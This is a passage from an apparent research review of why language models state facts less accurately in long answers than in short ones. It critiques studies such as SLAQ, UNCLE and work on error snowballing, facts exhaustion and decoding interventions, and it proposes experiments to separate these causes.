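In SLAQ, most models answered 30–50% of the questions correctly in both formats. Nearly all were more accurate on the short questions. The only exceptions were among the smallest models, which got few answers right in either format. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for almost every model, and signed alignment ranged from −0.51 to −0.01.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take the steady alignment as a sign that this level of consistency is built into language models and doesn't improve with size. The scores don't establish this, because similar alignment could hide a real improvement in the better models. Signed alignment of −0.51 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 25%, and −0.01 to about 50%. These values are close to those of the two models compared above. The models also range only from 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest systems are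 much bigger.

They also emphasise that every model had a negative signed alignment, and conclude that much of the agreement is shared failure. This is true of these questions, half of which are about obscure topics, but the same models could have positive scores on an easier set.

### Disagreement without a long answer

In SLAQ, 22–27% of facts got different grades in the short and long formats. Some of that disagreement would probably appear even between two short answers about the same fact.

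Grading errors are one reason a model's short and long answers appear to disagree. On a sample of 50 topics, Gemini's grades matched a human's for 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in the long ones. If the human was always right and Gemini's mistakes in the two formats were unrelated, about 12% of facts would have exactly one wrong grade, and even a perfectly consistent model would appear to disagree with itself on those facts. Correcting for this would reduce the disagreement in SLAQ to about 13–19%. The true correction may be smaller, because a fact that is hard to grade in one format is probably hard to grade in the other.

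The grading instructions also differed. Only those for long answers included a rule that Gemini should lean towards "wrong" if the text merely implied a fact. The rule is reasonable for long text, but it could slightly lower accuracy on long answers even if the model recalled the same facts.

Wording is another source of disagreement. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the model answered 23% of facts correctly with some sets of worked examples and incorrectly with others. On average, two of the ten sets could therefore have disagreed on at most about 13% of all facts. That is less than the disagreement in SLAQ, but the comparison is weak because the model, the questions and the grading were all different.

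SLAQ has no second short wording of each question to use as a baseline. A tester could add one by rephrasing all 3,000 questions, asking them in new sessions and grading the answers in the same way. If the two short wordings disagreed on 16% of facts and the short and long formats disagreed on 22%, most of the disagreement between formats would not be due to long answers. The baseline would also include the grader's mistakes, so it would account for those as well as the effect of rewording.

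Nearly all of the models in SLAQ were less accurate in long answers, which is better evidence of harm than the 22–27% disagreement between short and long answers. Random errors and changes of wording can cause disagreement by turning some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, but there is no obvious reason they would make long answers less accurate overall.

### Do later facts suffer because they come later?

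Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that retrieving facts becomes harder as the model handles more requests, which would mean that multi-fact interference gets worse as an answer proceeds.

The later facts may also be harder, since a program that writes questions from an article may start with the basics and then turn to details. To separate the two explanations, a tester needs the accuracy of the short answers at each position. If the short answers were right 54% of the time for the first fact and 34% for the fifth, the long format would lower accuracy by three points for the first and four for the fifth, and position would hardly matter. If they were right 45% of the time throughout, the long format would raise accuracy by six points for the first fact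 and lower it by 15 for the fifth.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't report short-form accuracy by position, but their first-position figure of 51.3% is slightly above the range in which most models scored on either format. If questions in all positions were equally difficult, this would probably mean that a long query improves recall of the first fact. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the first questions are easier.

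They also kept the five facts in one order. Changing the order would be a stronger check, because the tester could compare the same fact in different positions. Five rotations of the list put every fact in every position once, which takes 3,000 long answers per model instead of 600. Rotation mostly leaves the same facts next to each other, so random orders would be better for testing whether particular neighbours interfere.

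Omissions should be counted separately from wrong answers. A model that answers three points well and then stops gets two zeros at the end, as does a model that gets the last two points wrong. Both lower the score for later positions, but only wrong answers suggest that recall has failed. The missing checks can be done because WüNLP, a language-processing group at the University of Würzburg, has published the questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

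### When the long query makes a fact harder to find

The fifth short question about the Punic Wars names Hannibal. In the long query, the fourth point asks who the general was and the fifth asks what "he" crossed Italy with, so a model has to work out that "he" is Hannibal before it can recall the elephants. If it names the wrong general, it may well get both facts wrong. Because this makes the same fact harder to recall in the long query, it could lower accuracy in later positions and make errors occur together. One example can't establish how often this happens, but a tester could count such cases in the public data.

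*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) measured how much indirect questions reduce factual recall, asking for one fact at a time. The test covered 1,742 facts of nine types, such as capitals and official languages. A direct question might ask for the capital of Germany. The indirect version describes someone who arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, then asks which city the person goes to.

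The people in these stories had invented names that did not appear in several large text collections, so associations with real people could not affect the answers. The researchers tested nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Accuracy was generally lower for the indirect questions in all five languages.

Accuracy fell most on questions about capitals, native languages and company headquarters, and barely changed on questions about continents. Liu and colleagues suggest that the continent questions held steady because they have few possible answers. In English and Chinese, models did better on indirect questions about manufacturers than on direct ones, perhaps because the story made clear what kind of product the question was about. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but size made less difference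 among Qwen models.

When the researchers put real names from the five languages into the English stories, each model's accuracy typically changed by about one percentage point or less, so the loss came mainly from the rest of the wording.

Part of the loss may come from the strict grading. The reference answer had to appear at the very start of the output, so "Alex goes to Berlin" would be marked wrong. A story makes such a reply more likely, although the three worked examples before each question probably made it less common. If the loss is mostly real, a paired test can make long answers look worse just because the long query describes a fact less directly. Each point in the long query should therefore name its subject in the same words as the short question.

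### Streaks that need no cause

The models tested in SLAQ were also more likely to get a fact right if they had got the previous ones right. Accuracy was 57% after four correct facts and 24% after three wrong ones in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this "momentum" and connect it with snowballing.

The same pattern can arise if no answer affects any other. Suppose that a model gets 80% of the facts right in half of the topics and 20% in the other half, and that the facts within each topic are independent. Overall accuracy is 50%. A correct first answer makes it more likely that the topic is an easy one, with a probability of 80%. The chance that the next answer is also correct is then

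0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly easy, and the next answer has about an 80% chance of being correct. The earlier answers are evidence of whether the topic is easy, but they don't affect the later ones.

A smaller difference between topics can produce figures close to SLAQ's. In the last column below, the model gets 57% of the facts right in half of the topics and 19% in the other half. Facts within a topic are again independent.

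| Earlier facts in the same answer | Accuracy on the next fact in SLAQ | Accuracy from topic difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|
| The last one wrong | 30% | 32% |
| The last one right | 45% | 48% |
| The last three wrong | 24% | 24% |
| All four right | 57% | 57% |

This match doesn't prove that topic difficulty is the whole explanation, since 57% and 19% are values that fit the data. But topics that differ this much are quite plausible in a test with both famous and obscure subjects. If the figures combine all 16 models, differences between models would have a similar effect, because a correct answer would also be a sign of a stronger model. So the streaks are weak evidence of snowballing.

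A tester can take the short answers already collected, put the five for each topic in the order of the long query, and look for streaks. Each short answer came from a new session, so none could have influenced the next. If their streaks are as strong as those in the long answers, momentum explains little of the streaks in the long answers.

Testers can also check the order of correct and incorrect facts within each long answer. In an answer with five facts, two correct ones can occupy ten pairs of positions, four of them adjacent. If only the topic's difficulty mattered, the two correct facts would be adjacent in 40% of such answers. A much higher share, after adjusting for the higher accuracy of early positions, would suggest that neighbouring facts affect each other. To show that one error causes another, testers would need a further experiment in which they change an early fact and see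 what happens to the later ones.

### Can the network's activity predict agreement?

If a model recalls a fact in a similar way in both formats, the same parts of the network should matter each time. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested this in four small Qwen models. They set the output of each attention head (a unit that carries information between tokens) and each feed-forward layer to zero and measured how much the answer token's score changed. They then selected the most important parts until these accounted for at least 90% of the original score.

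They did this for 240 facts. The models got half of them right in both formats and the other half in only one. Overlap was the number of parts that mattered in both formats divided by the number that mattered in either. Overlap averaged 0.316 for facts that were right in both formats and 0.272 for those right in only one.

A simple classifier using six measures of similarity told the two groups apart with 76% accuracy (78% in the abstract), compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the predictive power came from one measure, which compared the attention heads that mattered most in each format. It had an AUC of 0.83 alone, compared with 0.81 for all six together, so the other five added nothing useful in this small sample.

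When both answers are right, some of the extra overlap in the parts of the network the model uses may come from matching words rather than a shared way of recalling the fact. Two correct answers usually contain many of the same words, while a correct and an incorrect answer are more likely to differ, and a model may need different parts of the network to write different words. Scoring the correct answer's tokens in both contexts, whatever the model wrote, would make the comparison fairer.

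The method doesn't save testers work either, since it requires both answers. The researchers spent 16 hours matching facts between the answers by hand, and the analysis then took 768 hours of computing, four times as long as generating all the answers for the 16 models. The method may help explain how disagreements arise, but testers can find them with much less computing by asking both questions.

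### Admitting uncertainty in each format

SLAQ counts every answer as right or wrong, so a model that says it is unsure gets no credit. *UNCLE* adds a third grade for uncertainty. It contains about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones about people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. A long question might ask for an introduction to *The Godfather* that covers its director, cast, running time and other details.

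The researchers first asked each short question five times at temperature 1 and counted the fact as known if at least one answer was correct. They then asked for a short and a long answer at temperature 0 and told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. GPT-4o graded each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Known facts stated correctly, alone | Known facts stated correctly, long answer | Unknown facts marked uncertain, alone | Unknown facts marked uncertain, long answer |
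|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 87.2% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.4% | 96.1% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 85.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 81.6% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.7% | 78.9% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

All ten models stated fewer known facts correctly in long answers than in short ones, by 1 to 11 points. This agrees with SLAQ on larger models and on facts from a different source. But the comparison favours short answers, because a fact counted as known only if the model had already answered a short question about it correctly. If the researchers had chosen facts that the models got right in long answers, the short answers might have looked worse. Nine of the ten models were still more accurate in short answers across all the facts they stated without hedging, a measure that doesn't depend on the "known" label.

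Even with an explicit instruction to mark unknown facts as uncertain, no model did so for more than 6% of them in either format. Most models marked slightly more in short answers, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 marked more in long ones.

Examples had a much larger effect on short answers than on long ones. Given ten examples of answers that expressed uncertainty, Llama 3 8B marked 86.2% of unknown facts as uncertain in short answers, but only 12.5% in long ones. It also became far too cautious in short answers, where it correctly stated only 23.4% of the facts it knew, compared with 75.8% in long ones. A tester who saw only the short answers would have concluded that this prompt made the model hedge about almost everything.

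Training on short questions didn't carry over well to long answers. After such training, Llama 3 8B marked 38.6% of unknown facts as uncertain in short answers and 13.4% in long ones. With training on long answers instead, the shares were 71.3% and 40.7%. The researchers conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones, but not the other way round.

General caution could explain part of that difference. The model trained on long answers correctly stated only 57.6% of known facts in long answers, down from 81.6% before training. The share of all facts that it either knew and stated correctly or didn't know and marked as uncertain barely rose, from 50.7% to 51.1%. For Mistral 7B, that share rose more, from 46.9% to 52.0%. Long training examples therefore seem necessary for teaching a model to hedge in long answers, but they don't ensure that it hedges about the right facts.

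### Newer models

No paired results for the frontier models of 2026 have turned up. SLAQ covers only small open models, and the strongest systems in *UNCLE*, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* makes a different comparison: models do worse when a user spreads a task over several messages than when one prompt contains it all. The tasks include coding, mathematics and summaries, so the loss may have little to do with stored facts.

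The closest evidence on stored facts comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3. They drew eight answers to each short question but did not ask for long answers. The strongest models failed the study's four-question standard on roughly three facts in ten. They missed some of those facts under every wording and may have missed others only when the question was reversed, so fewer than three in ten depend on ordinary rephrasing. That share may still be large enough to account for much of the disagreement in a paired test, which is another reason to include a second short wording.

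Obscure facts would be especially useful in such a test. The share of facts that frontier models had stored was only a few points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, but the share they could recall reliably was often more than 25 points lower. If long answers make recall harder, they are most likely to leave out these stored but less accessible facts. A model should do better in long answers on facts it gets right under all four short wordings, and a paired test could check this.

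## Finding out why long answers are less accurate

A paired test fixes the facts in advance. When a model writes freely, selection and context effects can both change its score, and a short calculation separates them.

Let *s* be the model's accuracy on a fact asked alone and *l* its accuracy on the same fact in a long answer. Let *q* be each fact's share of the short test and *w* its share of the long answers, which is zero if the model leaves the fact out. If E_q and E_w are averages weighted by these shares, then

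E_w[l] − E_q[s] = E_w[l − s] + (E_w[s] − E_q[s])

The left side is the long-answer score minus the short-test score. E_w[l − s] is the context effect, averaged over the facts the model stated in its long answers. The other term is the selection effect, which compares the model's short answers on those facts with its short answers on the facts in the test.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a short test, while 74% of the claims in its biographies are correct. The tester turns the facts in the biographies into short questions, asks them in new sessions, and finds that the model gets 80% right. The 14-point gap between the biographies and the short test combines a selection effect of +20 (80 − 60) and a context effect of −6 (74 − 80). Writing at length lowered the model's accuracy on the facts it stated by six points, but a tester who saw only the 60% and the 74% would think it had helped.

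The same reasoning applies to the early and late parts of one answer. Accuracy may fall because the earlier text makes recall harder. This is a context effect, and it includes both snowballing and multi-fact interference. Accuracy may also fall because a model asked for more text runs out of facts it knows reliably and adds doubtful ones, as the facts exhaustion hypothesis proposes. That would be a selection effect, and the model would get the late facts wrong even if asked about them alone.

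### Where the errors fall

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Meta's Llama 2 70B write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people. They split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each hold one piece of information, and looked for the point that best separated correct facts from incorrect ones. Their score for a biography is

½ × (share correct before the point + share incorrect after it)

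If 88% of the facts before the point are correct and 78% of those after it are wrong, the score is 0.83. The average score was 0.78, but this overstates the pattern, because the method picks the best of many possible points and would usually find some separation even in a random order. The researchers compared the biographies with shuffled versions and found that the separation was statistically significant in a little over 40% of the biographies.

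The average score was almost the same for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, although the share of correct facts rose from 35% to 45%. Stopping each of the largest model's biographies at its best point would have raised that share to 82% but removed more than half of the correct facts. Finding that point also requires knowing which facts are correct.

This pattern could arise because the model writes its best-known facts first or because its early errors lead to later ones, and the pattern alone doesn't show which. It also isn't universal. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of answers to WildHallucinations, a set of prompts on topics people have asked chatbots about. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy still declined steadily when the prompt dictated the facts and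 their order. The model couldn't have caused that decline by leaving doubtful facts until last, but the later questions may have been harder.

### Testing three explanations on GPT-4o

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes with experiments on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked for biographies of 183 people, changed only the requested length, and measured factual precision, the share of atomic facts that evidence supports. Their automatic grader checked each fact against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google.

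Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses and buildings, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Most of the decline in the biographies came early. If facts are spread evenly over the words, and a longer biography starts with roughly the content of a shorter one, the second hundred words must be about 90% accurate to bring the 200-word average down to 92.2%, and the remaining 300 about 89%. So precision drops after the opening and then barely changes. Sentence-by-sentence figures from another of their experiments fit this, with 97.1% for the first sentence, 92.0% for the second and 90.8% for everything after the first. If the model were steadily running out of knowledge, precision should keep falling, unless the model filled the space with safe generalities, as GPT-4o sometimes did.

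To see whether errors spread, Zhao and colleagues marked each fact as 1 if it was false and 0 if it was true, then computed the correlation between facts that were *k* places apart:

r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) ÷ Σ(x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the mark for fact *t* and x̄ is the error rate of that biography. Subtracting x̄ means that differences in topic difficulty can't create a correlation by themselves, as they can with the streaks in SLAQ. The correlation between neighbouring facts was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was close to zero for facts further apart.

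A correlation of 0.1, which Zhao and colleagues call weak, implies a large relative difference in error rates when errors are rare. If 9% of facts are false overall, about 18% of those that follow a false fact are false, compared with 8% of those that follow a true one. Some of the clustering may come from the grading rather than from one error causing another, because the grader splits each sentence into several facts and one mistaken clause can produce two false facts in a row.

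The researchers also planted errors. They took the first sentence of a biography, had a model change a detail, and asked GPT-4o to complete the biography from each version. In one example, the model changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| Version of the first sentence | Precision of the first sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
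| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The later text was just as accurate after the falsified sentence. However, the change was deliberately small, and most facts in the altered sentence were still true. Few later statements about an actor's films depend on his exact birth date. About 59 facts followed the first sentence, so if the planted error made one of them false in every biography, precision would fall by only 1.7 points. An error could therefore make the few facts that depend on it much less accurate while hardly changing the average.

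The planted sentence was also part of the user's prompt, which told GPT-4o to keep the sentence unchanged and add only accurate information, so the setup differs from a model continuing after its own mistake. In one case, the altered sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati, and GPT-4o then correctly described his show in Cleveland. It also left out his birth date, which it had got wrong in the original version. That omission raised precision without improving recall, so even this experiment mixes a context effect with a selection effect.

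A test of long context gives stronger evidence against the idea that errors spread. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a section on a person's early life, of varying length, followed by 200 words on their career. As the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, the precision of the career section rose slightly. GPT-4o makes many mistakes when it writes at length about someone's early life, so the longer first sections probably contained more errors without making the career section much less accurate. But a wrong school or home town has little bearing on the facts of a career, so this test, too, is weak evidence about facts that depend on each other.

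To test exhaustion directly, they compared 400-word answers on one topic with 400-word answers split equally between two. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when each answer covered two topics. For early life and career, for example, it was 88.3%, compared with 86.0% when each answer covered one.

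Zhao and colleagues concluded that exhaustion is the main cause. GPT-4o did worse when it had to find twice as much to write about each topic. The answers in both conditions were the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference. The difference is also larger than the 1.7-point drop in precision between 200-word and 500-word biographies.

The case is good but incomplete, because nobody asked GPT-4o separately about the facts that came late in its answers. A 400-word answer about someone's childhood contains more obscure facts than a 200-word one, but also more facts that depend on each other. A model whose early errors lead to later ones might therefore also be less accurate in longer answers on a single topic.

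One of the paper's examples fits the exhaustion explanation poorly. When GPT-4o wrote 100 words on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, it correctly said that he became Chief Justice of Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. It gave the year as 2009 in the 200, 300 and 400-word answers, and as 2010 again in the 500-word answer. The model hadn't run out of facts, since it was dating the same appointment each time. Something about the surrounding text or the wording changed the answer.

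### Do larger models compound their errors more?

Chakrabarti reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that errors lead to further errors, and more so in larger models. The study covers 11 open models from three families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote about 64 people, 401 topics from a set called LongFact++, and 48 subjects from WildHallucinations. Claude, Anthropic's model, graded the claims against web searches or, for WildHallucinations, a stored set of pages.

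Chakrabarti estimated how the chance of a true claim changes between the start of an answer (position 0) and its end (position 1):

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × position + u

where *p* is the chance that a claim is true and *u* is a separate adjustment for each answer, which allows for easy and hard topics. He reports the rise in false claims relative to the starting rate. On LongFact++, the rise was 87% for Qwen3-4B and 153% for Qwen3-32B, which makes the larger model look less reliable. Multiplying the starting rates by these rises gives a different picture.

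| Qwen3 model | False claims at the start | False claims at the end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 72% | 9 | 14% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 57% | 19 | 49% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49% | 23 | 87% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 42% | 20 | 97% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34% | 15 | 82% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28% | 17 | 153% |

The largest model ends with far fewer false claims than the 4B model, and its rise in percentage points is smaller. Its relative rise is large mainly because its starting rate is low. The relative rise is also limited for weak models. If 63% of a model's claims are false at the start, the rate can rise by at most 59% before every claim is false.

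Accuracy at the end of an answer doesn't steadily worsen with model size. On WildHallucinations, the same arithmetic gives about 82% false claims at the end for Qwen3-4B, about 70% for Qwen3-14B, and about 85% for Qwen3-32B. However, 48 subjects are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences.

Chakrabarti also compared claims that followed a false claim with claims that followed a true one. To reduce the influence of topic difficulty, he used only answers that contained both kinds.

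| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference in points | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

The relative risk is the error rate after a false claim divided by the error rate after a true one. It rises steadily with model size, but from 1.7B upwards the difference between the two rates in percentage points hardly changes. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after true claims. A false claim is therefore a stronger warning sign in a larger model, but these figures don't show that it causes more errors.

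They also don't show that the first error caused the second. The 8B model's relative risk was 2.85 across all answers, but 1.71 when only mixed answers were counted. An answer with one false claim in ten and an answer with nine in ten both count as mixed, so a stricter control for difficulty might lower the relative risk further.

The decline in accuracy with position has a similar problem, because facts exhaustion also increases as the answer goes on. If a model begins with what it knows best, its error rate will rise through the answer even if no claim affects any other. Chakrabarti argues that lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the decline, based on a comparison of WildHallucinations subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. The decline was statistically significant in ten of the 11 models for subjects with a page and in six for subjects without one. But a model can run out of facts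 about any subject. It probably has more reliable facts to put first when a Wikipedia page exists, so exhaustion could also produce a clearer decline for those subjects.

### What the intervention changed

Chakrabarti's strongest evidence comes from altering the model's choices as it writes. For each candidate token *x*, he compared the tested model, M, with a larger model from the same family, O:

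δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

A high δ means that the tested model rates a token much more highly than the larger model does. The average of δ over the tested model's choices measures how far apart the two models are. Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ around that average "decoding risk", and argues that it drives later errors. His intervention reduces the variance but keeps the average, μ, the same:

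q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The λ term makes tokens less likely when their δ is far from the average, and ν then corrects the average. A made-up example, in which the model chooses between three birth years, shows how this works.

| Year | Tested model | Larger model | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 (correct) | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 1880 | 25% | 45% | 11% |
| 1881 | 25% | 5% | 20% |

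The average of δ is still 0.26, but the variance has fallen by about a quarter. The correct year gains because the two models roughly agree on it.

The best version of the intervention cut the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% in six models. In Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed about as long and contained nearly as many claims, so the models didn't improve just by writing less. But the results for the Qwen and OLMo models come from only 20 to 23 answers per model. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

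The intervention may also import the larger model's knowledge. It acts when the larger model gives a high probability to a token whose probability is too low in the tested model, so it picks out places where the larger model may have knowledge that the smaller one lacks. It then uses the larger model's probability for every candidate. The invented example shows that information can still get through when the average is kept constant. The constant average does prevent the intervention from simply copying the larger model's top choice, and with other starting probabilities the rule can even make the correct answer less likely. Repeating the experiment with a second model that is just as fluent but lacks the relevant facts would show how much of the benefit comes from knowledge.

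Even without that problem, the main result wouldn't show that one error causes the next. The intervention acted between 15 and 48 times per answer on average, so it could have prevented each later error directly.

A second version comes closer to testing causation. Chakrabarti took answers with two false claims in a row, changed only the tokens between them, and found that the second claim was no longer false in 21–60% of cases. But he had selected answers whose second claim was false, so almost any change that made the model write a new claim would have produced some improvement. In mixed answers from Qwen3-8B, half of the claims after a false one were true without any intervention, which gives a rough benchmark of 50%. The intervention did no better than this, correcting 33–39% of the second claims in that model. For Qwen3-4B, the benchmark is 40%, and the intervention corrected 50–52%.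 A fairer comparison would disturb the same tokens at random by a similar amount.

### Why later errors may be harder to detect

Semantic entropy is a common way to detect false claims by checking whether a model's answers agree in meaning. Chakrabarti drew 25 answers to each prompt and sorted them by whether they supported a given claim, contradicted it or did neither. The entropy is zero if all 25 answers fall in the same group and higher if they are spread out. A high value means the claim may be false.

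In four Qwen3 models, disagreement was 28–34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims, so a detector that relies on disagreement would give weaker warnings for most of the errors. Chakrabarti concludes that the model can't detect these errors itself.

A simpler explanation may be that the 25 answers are separate attempts at the whole prompt and don't contain the first error. Suppose a biography invents an award and then describes the ceremony. The other answers probably don't mention the award or the ceremony, so all 25 fall in the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, although none of them agrees with the claim. A direct short question about awards might still reveal the invention. The figures also compare false claims only with other false claims, whereas a detector has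 to separate false claims from true ones.

### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies found that false claims cluster next to each other. Their results look further apart than they are because one study reports a correlation and the other a ratio. The correlation of 0.1 in GPT-4o corresponds to a relative risk of about 2.2 at an error rate of 9%, which is higher than any of Chakrabarti's figures for mixed answers. The effect is about 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 20 for most of the Qwen models.

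A rough calculation shows what such an effect can do. Let *a* be the error rate after a true claim and *r* the difference between the rates after false and true claims. If each claim is affected only by the one before it, the error rate settles at

a ÷ (1 − r)

For Qwen3-8B, with *a* at 29% and *r* at 0.21, the error rate would go from 29% for the first claim to 35% for the second and 36% for the third, then level off at 37%. For GPT-4o it would level off at 9% instead of 8%. So even if all the clustering were causal, it would raise the error rate only over the first few claims, and couldn't explain a decline in accuracy that continues through a long answer.

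Facts exhaustion is the most plausible explanation for a continuing decline in accuracy, though an early error could also cause errors much later. For example, a wrong birth year can affect what a biography later says about the person's death. Snowballing may still matter a great deal for claims that depend on an earlier error, as it did in the 2023 study of prime numbers and senators, where the models had to justify a wrong answer they had just given.

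The models also differed in how much they knew. About 9% of GPT-4o's facts were false, compared with 25% to 63% of the Qwen models' claims on LongFact++. A model that knows the facts well may recover from an error, as GPT-4o did with Trivisonno, while a weaker one continues from it. Consistent with this, planted errors did more harm on harder questions in Jia and Mu's experiments. None of these models is near the frontier in late 2026, so we don't know how much each cause contributes in current systems.

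### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would compare answers that are identical except for one error. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) asked models factual questions, pressed them to accept a false answer, and saved the conversation when a model gave in. They then ran several continuations that ended with the same question but had different histories. Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full history, and 42 of 46 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. The other models they tested this way showed no reliable difference. The same method can be used to study long answers, but the results don't carry over directly because the false claims came from a persistent user.

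The tester would let the model write a biography, then find the first false claim, which is a natural error. The tester would save the text through that claim and make a second version that corrects only the claim. Biographies with an early error are probably about people the model knows less well, so the tester should compare these two versions rather than different biographies. The corrected claim could itself act as a hint, so a third version should leave it out.

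The tester would also take biographies that are correct so far and insert an error. Inserted errors are easier to control, but they may be less convincing than the model's own. Nam and colleagues picked errors at random from the available options and still saw accuracy fall, so an error can lower accuracy even if the model was unlikely to make it. A careful tester would include both random errors and wrong answers that the model sometimes gives when the question is asked on its own. All of this text should appear as the model's own writing, not as part of the user's request. Some commercial systems don't allow that, so the full experiment may need open models.

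Each version then continues with the same requests for later facts, only some of which depend on the error. If a biography of Einstein gives his birth year as 1881, his age when he published special relativity in 1905 depends on the error, but the name of his first wife doesn't. To keep the wording constant and change only the earlier text, the tester could end every version with the same unfinished sentence, such as "When he published special relativity, Einstein was aged", and let the model complete it. Giving the model the same sentence in a new session, without the biography, measures its accuracy on the fact alone.

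To test exhaustion, the tester also has to let the model continue freely and then ask about each claim it makes, in a new session each time. The questions mustn't assume that the claim is true. If the model invented a prize, for example, "When did she win it?" could lead it to invent a date as well, so it's better to ask "Which awards did she win?"

The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Later facts that depend on the error | Unrelated later facts | Late facts the model chose, asked alone |
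|---|---|---|---|
| Snowballing | Worse after the error | No change | As accurate as early ones |
| Errors make all recall worse | Worse after the error | Worse after the error | As accurate as early ones |
| Long text or interference | Worse than alone, even without an error | Worse than alone, even without an error | As accurate as early ones |
| Facts exhaustion | No change | No change | Less accurate than early ones |

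Several of these could be true at once, so the sizes of the effects matter. Suppose that accuracy on the requested facts is 80% when the model is asked about them alone and 79% after a correct biography. After an error, it is 78% for unrelated facts and 55% for dependent ones. If one later fact in ten depends on the error, the error lowers average accuracy by

0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.3 points

The average hides a severe effect on a few facts, which is what the experiment with falsified first sentences could have missed.

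Now suppose that in the freely written text, early claims are 95% accurate and late claims 85%. When the tester asks about the same facts alone, the model gets 96% of the early ones and 89% of the late ones right. Seven points of the ten-point drop are a selection effect, because the model knew the late facts less well to begin with. The other three come from the context effect, which lowers accuracy by one point for the early facts and four points for the late ones.

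The experiment needs about 900 facts of each kind to measure the difference between two versions to within 2.5 percentage points, if 15% of the facts switch between right and wrong. It needs more if many of the facts come from the same biography. To see whether errors accumulate, the tester could also keep length constant and vary the number of errors, as Sinha and colleagues did in their addition task.

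## Measuring fabrication in long answers

A tester who asks when Einstein moved to Princeton has already decided that the move is worth mentioning, but a model writing a biography has to choose which facts to include. Two models with the same short-form score can therefore differ in how much they fabricate in long answers. Suppose that each answers 40% of the short questions about a little-known botanist correctly. Asked for her biography, one writes five true sentences and stops, while the other fills a page with claims, half of them invented.

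A short-form test also can't show whether a model marks doubtful claims in an otherwise confident paragraph, or where in a long answer fabrication begins. The models in *UNCLE* rarely marked such claims, even when told to. Testing for either requires collecting free-form long answers and grading each claim.

### From an answer to a score

Automatic graders usually split an answer into atomic facts, rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, retrieve evidence, judge each fact against the evidence, and combine the verdicts. Consider this invented answer:

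"Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. He published the special theory of relativity in 1905, while working at the patent office in Bern. It won him the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921. He moved to Princeton in 1933 and died there in 1955."

| Sentence | Atomic facts, rewritten to stand alone | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Einstein was born in Ulm. Einstein was born in 1879. | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Einstein worked at the Bern patent office in 1905. | 2 of 2 |
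| 3 | Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein's prize was for 1921. Einstein's prize was for special relativity. | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933. Einstein died in Princeton. Einstein died in 1955. | 3 of 3 |

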